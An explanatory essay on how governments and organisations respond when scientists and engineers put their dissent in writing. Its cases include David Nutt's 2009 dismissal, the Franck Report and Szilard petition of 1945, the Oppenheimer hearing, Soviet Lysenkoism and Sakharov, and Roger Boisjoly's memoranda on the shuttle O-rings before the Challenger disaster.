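# How institutions respond when scientists dissent in writing from official positions

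## What is written dissent, and what can an institution do with it?

Governments, public agencies and companies rely on scientists and engineers, both employees and outside advisers, when they make decisions about weapons, medicines, spacecraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Sometimes one of these experts concludes that a decision is wrong. Many say nothing or raise the objection in a meeting. Others write it down, sign it and send it to someone, and the institution then has to deal with the document, even if only by filing it.

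An official position is a policy, finding or decision that an institution presents as its own and expects its staff to carry out. Written dissent is a document in which an expert who works for or advises the institution disagrees with that position and gives reasons. This definition excludes criticism from people with no tie to the institution. It also excludes a report that an adviser submits before the institution has decided, although the report can become dissent if the institution then decides against it.

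Written dissent takes six common forms:

- An internal memorandum goes up the line to a manager, a director or a minister. Outsiders may not learn of it for decades, if ever.
- A minority report is a dissenting statement that members of an expert body publish with, or beside, the majority's finding.
- A channel message travels through a dissent channel, an official procedure through which staff can submit disagreement and which promises them a reply and protection.
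- A petition collects signatures, usually from colleagues, and asks the people in charge for something specific.
- An open letter also addresses the people in charge, but its signatories publish it, so the public reads it at the same time.
- A resignation letter states the disagreement and ends the author's tie to the institution.

### Dissent, whistleblowing and leaking

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected illegality, danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. It overlaps with dissent. An engineer who writes that a component may fail and kill people is both disagreeing with the decision to use it and reporting a danger. But dissenters often allege no wrongdoing and think only that a lawful, properly made decision is a mistake.

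The law treats reporting wrongdoing differently from disagreeing with a policy. British employment law, for example, protects a worker who discloses a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, but gives no comparable protection to an expert who thinks a lawful policy rests on a poor reading of the evidence. Such an expert depends on the institution's own rules and goodwill, and researchers at AI companies can be in the same position.

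Leaking means passing confidential material to outsiders without permission, whether or not the material contains anyone's opinion. An open letter that draws only on public facts is therefore not a leak. Employment contracts commonly forbid disclosing confidential information, but few forbid disagreement, so an employer who wants to get rid of a dissenter has an easier case if it can describe the dissent as a leak. That stated reason is a pretext if it hides the employer's real motive.

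### Three responses, three outcomes

Institutions respond to written dissent in three broad ways, each of which leaves traces.

| Response | What the institution does | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Stops the dissent from reaching decision-makers or the public, or punishes its author for it | A withheld text; an order not to publish; a dismissal, demotion or loss of access soon afterwards |
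| Toleration | Lets the author state and record the dissent without punishment, whether or not anyone acts on it | The text on file or in print; the author still in post |
| Absorption | Takes the dissent into its own procedures or language | A reversed decision; a new rule; the dissenter's phrases in official documents |

Absorption is substantive if the decision changes and nominal if it does not. Retaliation is a penalty imposed because someone dissented or reported. The signs of these responses are evidence but not proof, since a dismissal can have a cause other than dissent, and an author can keep her job without anyone having opened her memorandum.

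An institution can also do several of these things at once, so a single verdict on a case, such as "they silenced him" or "they listened", tends to mislead. It is better to ask separately what happened to the document, the author and the policy. For example, a minister may read a memorandum with care and still dismiss its author, or an agency may promote a dissenter and leave the disputed decision unchanged.

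### Who writes and who leaves

The standard account of how people respond to an organisation they think is going wrong comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. In a later article, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he described voice as complaining "while continuing as a member or customer, in the hope of improving matters".

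Whether people choose exit or voice depends largely on what each requires of them. Hirschman, looking back on the book, explained that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty is present, and voice as typically requiring members' time, effort and perhaps money. People with somewhere else to go will therefore often leave without voicing their objections. Zhang notes in a review of the book that talented people can move most easily, so a group may lose early the people best placed to explain what is wrong with it. Loyalty slows these departures. Zhang summarises it as a fairly calculating attachment, based on a belief that the organisation will make more right decisions than wrong ones over time.

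The account predicts that experts who write dissenting memoranda will mostly be those who are attached to the institution and still think it can improve, while those with good outside offers and little attachment will leave quietly. In an essay on Hirschman, Lowenstein (2025) observes that people who use voice can still exit later, but exit rules out using voice afterward. This suggests that a dissenter has reason to write first and resign only if writing fails. Lowenstein adds that exit is hard to interpret, since a restaurant that loses a customer does not know whether the hamburger was to blame. A resignation letter removes that ambiguity, but its author gives up a position inside the institution.

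The model fits employees less well in one respect. Hirschman listed time, effort and money as the burdens of voice, but the heaviest burden for a dissenting employee may be losing the job. He also came to think that voice had been underrated, and discussed situations in which the burden of speaking up becomes a benefit.

### David Nutt and the classification of cannabis

A British case from 2009 shows how much the three outcomes can differ. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs is a statutory body of unpaid experts that advises the Home Secretary, the interior minister, on drug control. The law sorts drugs into classes A, B and C, which determine the penalties. At the time, possession carried up to two years in prison for a class C drug and up to five for class B. Cannabis had been moved from B to C, and in 2007 the government asked the council whether that was still right. The council's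 2008 report found a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, and recommended keeping cannabis in class C. Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, accepted the report's other recommendations but returned cannabis to class B, citing public perception, policing priorities and the need to err on the side of caution. The council's opinion had matched the law until then, but after her decision any member who kept defending it was dissenting.

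David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist who had sat on the council since 2000 and became its chair, did go on defending it. In a July 2009 lecture at King's College London, he compared the risks of cannabis with more familiar ones. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies published the lecture that October as *Estimating drug harms* (Nutt, 2009). Cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, he reported, while tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. The government would have to stop about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis to prevent a single episode of schizophrenia. He also presented a ranking of 20 substances on nine kinds of harm, covering physical damage, dependence and social effects. Alcohol came fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis eleventh and ecstasy, a class A drug,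 eighteenth, according to the Centre's summary that accompanied the lecture, also titled *Estimating drug harms*.

Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," Johnson wrote in a letter quoted in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009). In the dismissal message, he also accused Nutt of going beyond matters of evidence and "lobbying for a change of government policy", as Discover's *The Politics of Psychopharmacology* reported, and stressed that the government's messages on drugs must be clear. Johnson told the Commons that Nutt's role was to advise and not to criticise, according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*.

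These reasons concern what a chair may say in public, not errors in the lecture's figures, and Johnson had some basis for them. Besides presenting data, Nutt had argued that using drug law to send political messages undermined the law. He had also announced that the scientists had "won the intellectual argument" over ecstasy, which ministers had kept in class A against the council's advice. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) defended the dismissal by citing what Nutt had agreed to when he became chair.

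Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* that academics protested at the government's treatment of Nutt. The government ordered an inquiry into how the council should operate in future. Nutt's publisher, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, objected that he had spoken as a professor at Imperial College and that the Home Office had cleared the speech beforehand. Johnson disputed part of this in a letter quoted in the news report *Johnson: I did not mislead the House*. He accepted that the government had known about the King's College lecture, but said it had not known about a further presentation on 29 October or the newspaper article Nutt wrote to go with it.

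Anyone could still download the lecture, and 400 people came to a public meeting where Nutt gave his side. But the case counts as suppression under the definitions above, because the minister punished Nutt for what he had published. Nutt lost an unpaid post and kept his university chair, a far milder penalty than an employee risks.

Nutt's colleagues then had to choose between exit and voice. Les King, a chemist, and Marion Walker, a pharmacist, resigned almost at once. Simon Campbell, John Marsden and Ian Ragan followed after the council met Johnson on 10 November. Dunt, in *Scientific advisors lash out at the government*, reported Campbell's complaint that Johnson had talked of building trust with the council, and that the Home Office had then announced Campbell's resignation while he was still on the train home. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs' *Annual Report* for 2009–10 lists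 seven members besides Nutt who stood down in October and November, but it doesn't give their reasons. Press accounts link five of the departures to Nutt's dismissal.

The council's members had careers elsewhere and little to lose by leaving, yet most stayed. The departures did more damage than their number would suggest. One working group lost its chair, another was merged into a standing committee after King left, and the council had to bring in outside consultants for its inquiry into mephedrone, a new stimulant. This is roughly the loss of expertise one would expect from Hirschman's account.

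Some of the members who stayed were waiting for new rules. More than 20 senior scientists had proposed in an open letter that disagreeing with government policy and discussing the evidence in public "can not be grounds for criticism or dismissal", as quoted in the British Ecological Society's *Row over Scientific Independence Continues*. On 24 March 2010, UK ministers issued the *Principles of scientific advice to government*, which gave the scientists part of what they had asked for. Advisers may state their advice publicly even when it appears to conflict with policy. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published and should explain in public why they depart from it. On important matters, they should normally meet the committee's chair before departing from its advice. But the principles do not explicitly rule out dismissal for disagreement, and they do not cover employed civil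 servants, who are subject to other codes. They also include a clause that neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust".

Critics had opposed that clause at the draft stage. Ministers kept it but dropped a different phrase, about working together "to reach a shared position", according to Corbyn (2010) in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*. Polly Taylor, a veterinary anaesthetist who had stayed on after Nutt's dismissal to see the final text, resigned over it. She feared that a minister could use such a subjective test to dismiss anyone. Chemistry World's *Rules for treatment of scientific advice in UK government unsatisfactory* also reported her account that, days later, the full council saw the final mephedrone report only hours before Johnson announced his decision on it. If she was right, ministers had published a rule about allowing time to consider advice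 and broken it within a week. Eric Carlin, another member, resigned over the haste, according to The Independent.

The dispute changed the written rules for advisers, but cannabis stayed in class B. Nutt set up a rival body, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, and Nutt (2010) published a new ranking in which alcohol scored 72 for overall harm, heroin 55 and crack cocaine 54. The ranking matched the legal classes poorly. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson criticised his method in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They argued that a single score hides different kinds of harm that cannot be added together, and that a drug's harms depend partly on the laws in force. Ministers gave a different reason for refusing to change the classification. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Home Office minister in the government that had since replaced Johnson's, was asked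 in the House of Lords whether the new report would lead to a rethink. She answered that there would be no review because the criminal justice system needed a stable classification (Hansard, *Tuesday 9th November 2010*, 2010).

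## How did the American and Soviet governments treat scientists who objected in writing?

David Nutt could publish his lecture, and the post he lost was unpaid. Scientists on secret weapons programmes are in a weaker position, because the state decides who may read what they write and can withdraw the security clearance they need for their work. The American atomic bomb programme is an unusually well-documented example, because many of the papers its scientists and the government exchanged in 1945 survive in a single archive file.

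### The Franck Report

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. By spring 1945 its scientists had finished most of their share of the work, and some began to think about what would follow. The Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators, was advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the same question. On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the laboratory, briefed his staff on 2 June. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

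Nine days later a committee of seven had written a reply. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, chaired it, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) based its case mainly on the future security of the United States and much less on the deaths of Japanese civilians. The committee wrote that other countries already knew the basic physics and no one could corner the world's uranium, so the American monopoly would last only a few years. After that, they argued, a larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. They believed the country could be safe only under an international agreement with real inspection, or by scattering its industry and population across the continent.

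An agreement would require trust, and the committee thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. They proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations (then the wartime alliance) in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to Japan. If international control proved impossible, they argued, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early, while delay would let the United States lengthen its lead. They advised against an early surprise attack in either case.

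Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June. He raised doubts about its recommendations in a covering memorandum but urged Stimson to study it, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Stimson then asked the Interim Committee's scientific panel for its view (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016, *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*). The panel consisted of Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and Compton himself, who therefore helped to judge the objection he had forwarded.

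The panel answered on 16 June. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told Stimson that scientists disagreed, and summarised both sides. They recommended informing Britain, Russia, France and China before using the bomb. But they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

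Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that the panel considered a different audience for the demonstration than Franck's committee had. The committee wanted to impress the allies and so prepare the way for arms control, while the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel's members could have been right about Japan without answering the committee's main argument, which was political, and they had just disclaimed expertise in politics.

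The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on 21 June. Five days later George Harrison, Stimson's assistant for the project, reminded him of the scientists' objections in a memorandum that summarised the Franck Report's arguments. So six weeks before Hiroshima, Stimson had at least an outline of the case against surprise use, whether or not he ever read the full 16-page report. The committee did accept one idea that many of the scientists shared, and recommended that President Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming Allied conference. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

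### Szilard's petition

Szilard wanted to put the moral case directly to the president. His first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It won 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), and he rewrote it to broaden its support. He also sent copies to colleagues at the project's sites in Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter of 4 July (*Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence.

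The final version of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* is dated 17 July 1945. The signatories conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight, but they asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted Truman himself to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

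Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed his petition, according to a list that Gene Dannen compiled from archive records. They ranged from an assistant director of the laboratory to a technician. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and Nickson, are on the list. Howard Gest, a young chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, later counted the signatures in the archive file. His *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* gives a total of about 152 for three petitions, including at least 67 from Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge text differed from Szilard's and asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition.

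Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. He gave the papers to Compton on 19 July, with one copy in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who administered the project's Oak Ridge district. Nichols sent them to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, on 25 July. The same day, the War Department ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, and Harrison put them in the secret file.

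Nichols had recommended forwarding them to Truman "with the proper comments", explaining that this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas and confine them to "proper channels". Official channels were therefore useful to the army even if nobody read what the scientists sent.

The best evidence for why the papers were not sent to the White House is a file memorandum that Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote in May 1946. He recorded that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel. He saw no useful purpose in forwarding the papers, particularly because the president was abroad. Arneson also described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the present war, but left out its condition about surrender terms. His argument about the panel is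 also weak, because the panel had reported a month before the final petition was written.

Truman never saw the petition, according to the National Security Archive. It is less clear whether Stimson did. Gest gives conflicting dates for Stimson's return from Europe, writing in one place that he had returned on 30 July and in another that he was still there on 1 August. Gest found no later comment on the petition by Truman or Stimson.

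### The Chicago poll

While the petition was circulating, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, to poll the staff. Section chiefs showed some of their staff five options, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective, militarily, in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
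| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

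Nichols added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, and both include the 46 percent who chose a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean a strike on a small military target or an explosion that killed few people. Either way, those respondents also wanted Japan to have a new chance to surrender before full use. In his covering letter, Nichols treated the poll as support for the existing plans, although those plans included no pause for Japan to surrender.

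### Secrecy and punishment after the war

The army kept the petition secret even after the bomb had become public. In an interview that Gest quotes, Szilard recalled that he tried to release the text after the bombings and that Groves had it reclassified. An officer then sent Szilard a three-page letter, also stamped secret. The officer supposed that Groves did not want readers to think there had been dissension in the project. A copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) at the University of California, San Diego is stamped as declassified in July 1957, but Gest dates the declassification to September 1958.

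The Franck Report came out sooner, but army censors changed it first. Rabinowitch applied to publish it in January 1946, and it appeared that May in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Some of the cuts concerned technical matters, such as the possible use of thorium. Others were purely political, including the committee's warning that surprise use might destroy all chance of an international agreement. One line had been inked over so heavily that Wellerstein deciphered it only in 2014, from the original. In it the committee feared that other nations would come to regard the United States as a "nascent Germany", though he was not certain of the word "nascent". Wellerstein suspects that the censors had in mind the debate then under way in Congress over whether civilians or soldiers should control atomic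 energy.

There is less evidence that the army punished the scientists. Groves already had Szilard under surveillance. On 4 July he asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, explains that any disclosure of secrets would have allowed Groves to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Dannen also found two undated lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave departure dates for many of them. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. They may have, but many people left the project when the war ended, and the lists alone do not show that anyone lost a job for signing.

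### Could the 1945 documents have changed the decision?

Historians' views of the scientists' dissent differ mostly because they disagree about why the United States used the bomb. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Barton Bernstein argues that the president and his circle never questioned whether using the bomb was legitimate, and so did not look for alternatives. In his view, the petition could not halt the project's momentum, and Gest, who signed it, came to agree. Gar Alperovitz contends that officials did know of alternatives, such as softening the demand for unconditional surrender, and were thinking mainly about the Soviet Union. If he is right, the Franck committee was warning about an effect on Moscow that some officials wanted. Martin Sherwin observes that the committee and the government both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviets, but drew opposite conclusions.

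Wellerstein has recently argued that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and did not fully understand the one major decision he did make, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, 2025). Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls the book a major contribution. Wellerstein's account makes it most plausible that the petition was a lost opportunity, since a president who had not thought the question through might have learned something from it. But Clark Clifford, a Truman aide, recalled in his 1991 memoir that Truman said he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough.

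It is also unclear whether the scientists' proposals would have worked. Von Hippel and Yoshida examined two possible demonstrations near Tokyo. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. An explosion over forest within 50 kilometres of the city would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think the forest explosion could "possibly" have done as much to end the war as the bombing of two distant cities, but doubt that restraint would have prevented an arms race with Stalin.

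On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese government did not accept them. If Truman had read the petition on 1 August, he could have claimed that he had already done most of what it asked. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough, because the declaration mentioned neither the bomb nor the emperor's future. Herbert Bix adds that Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even if the Allies had clarified the emperor's status.

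The petition came late, and officials kept it from President Truman. The Franck Report arrived eight weeks before Hiroshima, and Stimson had a summary of its arguments, but the policy stayed the same. So it seems unlikely that delivering the petition would have changed the policy.

### The 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, scientists had a formal way to object. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, had a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, which Oppenheimer chaired. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

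The eight members present reported on 30 October and unanimously advised against it. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, so they were not relying on a claim that the bomb was impossible. They also recommended producing more fissile material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield. Where they differed was on how binding American restraint should be, and they set that out in two annexes:

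- Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in the majority annex that the country should never build the weapon, which might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviets built one, they thought, the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer.
- Fermi and I. I. Rabi, in the minority annex, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to an international pledge, and proposed inviting other nations to renounce the weapon too. They expected that existing instruments could detect a test if anyone broke the promise.

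The Atomic Energy Commission's five members split three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and sent their views to Truman. He referred the question to a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who had doubts. The committee met Truman for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, was told that they could, and announced the same day that work would go ahead.

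Unlike Szilard's, this objection reached the president. It had been requested as advice before any decision was made, and became dissent only when Truman rejected it. The government tolerated the objection internally but kept the report secret until the 1970s. Officials also restricted public debate. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who opposed the programme.

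### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets until the matter was settled. Kenneth Nichols, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the letter of charges. He was the officer who had forwarded Szilard's petition in 1945. Most of the letter dealt with Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives and his false statements to security officers during the war. Nichols also listed Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb and alleged that it had continued after Truman decided to develop the weapon.

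A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954 and unanimously found him loyal. But Eisenhower had replaced the older loyalty test with a wider one, which required that access to secrets be clearly consistent with national security. Under this test, two of the three members voted against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. Their reasons included his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which they called "disturbing" and thought had discouraged other scientists. On 29 June the commissioners also voted four to one against restoring it. The majority wrote that his views on the bomb had played no part in their decision, and cited defects of character and his associations. The two dissenters, the chemist Ward Evans on the board and the physicist Henry Smyth on the commission, were the only scientists on either body.

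All eight signatories of the 1949 report, including Oppenheimer, had advised against the crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the other seven kept their standing. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chair of the advisory committee. So dissent alone did not bring a hearing. Oppenheimer differed from the others in his left-wing past, his influence and his enemies, among them Lewis Strauss, who had voted for the crash programme in 1949 and chaired the commission in 1954. The security file gave his enemies a way to act on the old policy quarrel, but without that quarrel, probably no one would have reopened a file whose main contents the government had known for years.

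The procedure was unfair in ways that later became public. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and Strauss received reports of them. The board studied secret files that the defence could not see. On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules. Her order did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer, who died in 1967, should have had a clearance.

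### Lysenko and the letter of three hundred

Unlike American physicists, Soviet biologists worked under a government that had adopted a scientific theory as its official position. The theory was that of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed and taught that plants could pass on characteristics acquired from their surroundings. He promised quick improvements in harvests. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed him. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

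The argument remained open for some years after that. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the Communist Party's science section, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side. The Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences then met from 31 July to 7 August, and Lysenko opened the meeting with an address that Stalin had personally edited. Several geneticists spoke against the address. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved it, and some of those opponents recanted in the hall. *Pravda* printed a letter to Stalin in which Zhdanov admitted his mistake. Iosif Rapoport, a geneticist and decorated war veteran, refused to recant and lost both his post and his party membership.

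Ministries and institutes then dismissed geneticists, shut laboratories and withdrew textbooks. Accounts of the purge often cite an estimate of about 3,000 people dismissed or demoted.

After Stalin died in 1953, biologists began to organise. In October 1955 they sent the party leadership a letter, now known as the letter of three hundred, which 297 scientists eventually signed. They argued that Lysenko's rule had damaged Soviet farming, biology and the country's reputation, and asked for his removal. A group of physicists, among them Pyotr Kapitsa, Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, wrote separately in support. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, raised the matter with Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, who reportedly called the letter outrageous.

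The signatories escaped the kind of purge that followed the 1948 session, and in April 1956, six months after the letter, Lysenko gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy. The letter probably helped, but Khrushchev had denounced Stalin in February, and many of Stalin's favourites were losing influence at the same time. Khrushchev still admired Lysenko and returned him to the presidency in 1961 for about a year. Lysenko's doctrine kept official protection for almost a decade after his 1956 resignation. He lost his institute early in 1965, after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964.

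### Sakharov's essay

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected privately for years before he published an objection. At a Kremlin meeting in July 1961 he passed Khrushchev a note arguing against resuming nuclear tests. At the dinner that followed, Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests and told him to leave politics to the politicians. The tests went ahead, and Sakharov kept his job. In June 1964 he spoke in the Academy of Sciences against the election of one of Lysenko's allies, and the members voted the candidate down. In July 1967 he wrote to the leadership in favour of an agreement with the United States to limit missile defences and asked for permission to discuss the subject in the press, which they refused.

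Andrei Sakharov's essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom* began to circulate in typescript in the spring of 1968. Sakharov warned that a nuclear war would be collective suicide and that missile defences made one more likely. He argued that the socialist and capitalist systems should move closer together, and called for an end to censorship and the release of political prisoners. A Dutch newspaper printed the essay on 6 July and *The New York Times* on 22 July. Within weeks the Soviet authorities barred him from the secret weapons centre where he had worked for 18 years. He returned to academic research in Moscow the following year. The authorities exiled him to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, after he had campaigned for human rights for a decade and publicly criticised the invasion of Afghanistan.

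Sakharov objected internally first and was forced out after that failed, which is the order Hirschman's account suggests. The Soviet authorities had tolerated much the same opinions on missile defence when he expressed them in secret letters. They acted once foreigners could read those opinions, along with his criticism of Soviet censorship.

### Were physicists safer because the state needed them?

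Soviet ideologists planned a conference for March 1949 that might have condemned relativity and quantum mechanics as the 1948 session had condemned genetics, but the authorities cancelled it. Kurchatov is said to have warned Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who supervised the bomb programme, that without those theories there would be no bomb. The story comes from later recollections, and historians dispute how far the bomb explains the cancellation. Still, the government did not impose an official doctrine on physics, and physicists used their standing to protect other scientists. After 1955, some geneticists found work in Kurchatov's own institute.

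Individual physicists were less protected than physics itself. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in 1945 to complain about Beria's management of the bomb project and ask to leave it. He stayed out of prison, but he lost his institute in 1946 and did not get it back until after Stalin's death. The timing of other cases suggests that scientists also lose protection as governments need them less. The Chicago laboratory had done most of its work when Szilard petitioned. The United States had tested a hydrogen device in 1952, before the proceedings against Oppenheimer began, and Sakharov had finished his main weapons work by 1968. If the argument applies to AI researchers, whose skills are also scarce, their protection would depend on how long that scarcity lasts.

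The government's need for scientists' work doesn't explain the fate of the geneticists very well either. Famine had struck the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947, and the government needed better crops at least as badly as it needed a bomb. Stalin believed Lysenko would supply them. A failed bomb test would have exposed false physics immediately, whereas Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on the weather or saboteurs. Physicists were safer partly because the government would soon find out who could produce a working bomb.

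American officials did not require dissenting scientists to say they had been wrong, whereas Soviet geneticists in 1948 had to renounce genetics to keep their posts. The Americans used secrecy to keep the public out of the debate, routed written objections so that they would not reach the president, and used a clearance hearing to exclude Oppenheimer from future debates. Rabi kept his clearance without changing his opinion, and Oppenheimer directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton after 1954.

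## Why did engineers' written warnings not stop the Challenger and Columbia disasters?

NASA, the American space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts, and engineers had put their concerns in writing before both. The atomic scientists had questioned national policy, but these engineers were judging whether hardware was safe, which was their job.

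### The O-rings and Boisjoly's memorandum

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, which workers joined at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill, so a ring had to spring back into shape within a fraction of a second. The widening gap could also defeat the second ring, which was meant as a backup. From December 1982, NASA classed the seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

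After a launch in January 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. His colleagues calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. Thiokol then squeezed a ring between two plates and pulled the plates apart at roughly the speed of the real joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Colder rings clearly took longer to recover, but the test could not show at what temperature a real joint would fail, since shuttles had flown safely at around 75°F, where the test ring had lost contact. NASA did not see the results until July. Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that Thiokol's managers had considered them too sensitive to release.

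By 31 July 1985, engineers had found that a ring in another type of joint had burned through in three places. That day Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for an official full-time team to fix the seals but did not ask NASA to stop flying in the meantime. His boss endorsed the memorandum and stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", which limited its circulation.

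Thiokol made the team official, and it met on 15 August, but it never got the staff or equipment it needed. In October, Boisjoly complained that a purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone placed an order. The same month, he asked roughly 130 outside experts at a conference for help, but NASA had instructed him not to mention the urgency of the problem. This was nominal absorption, in that managers granted the memorandum's request on paper while flights continued as before.

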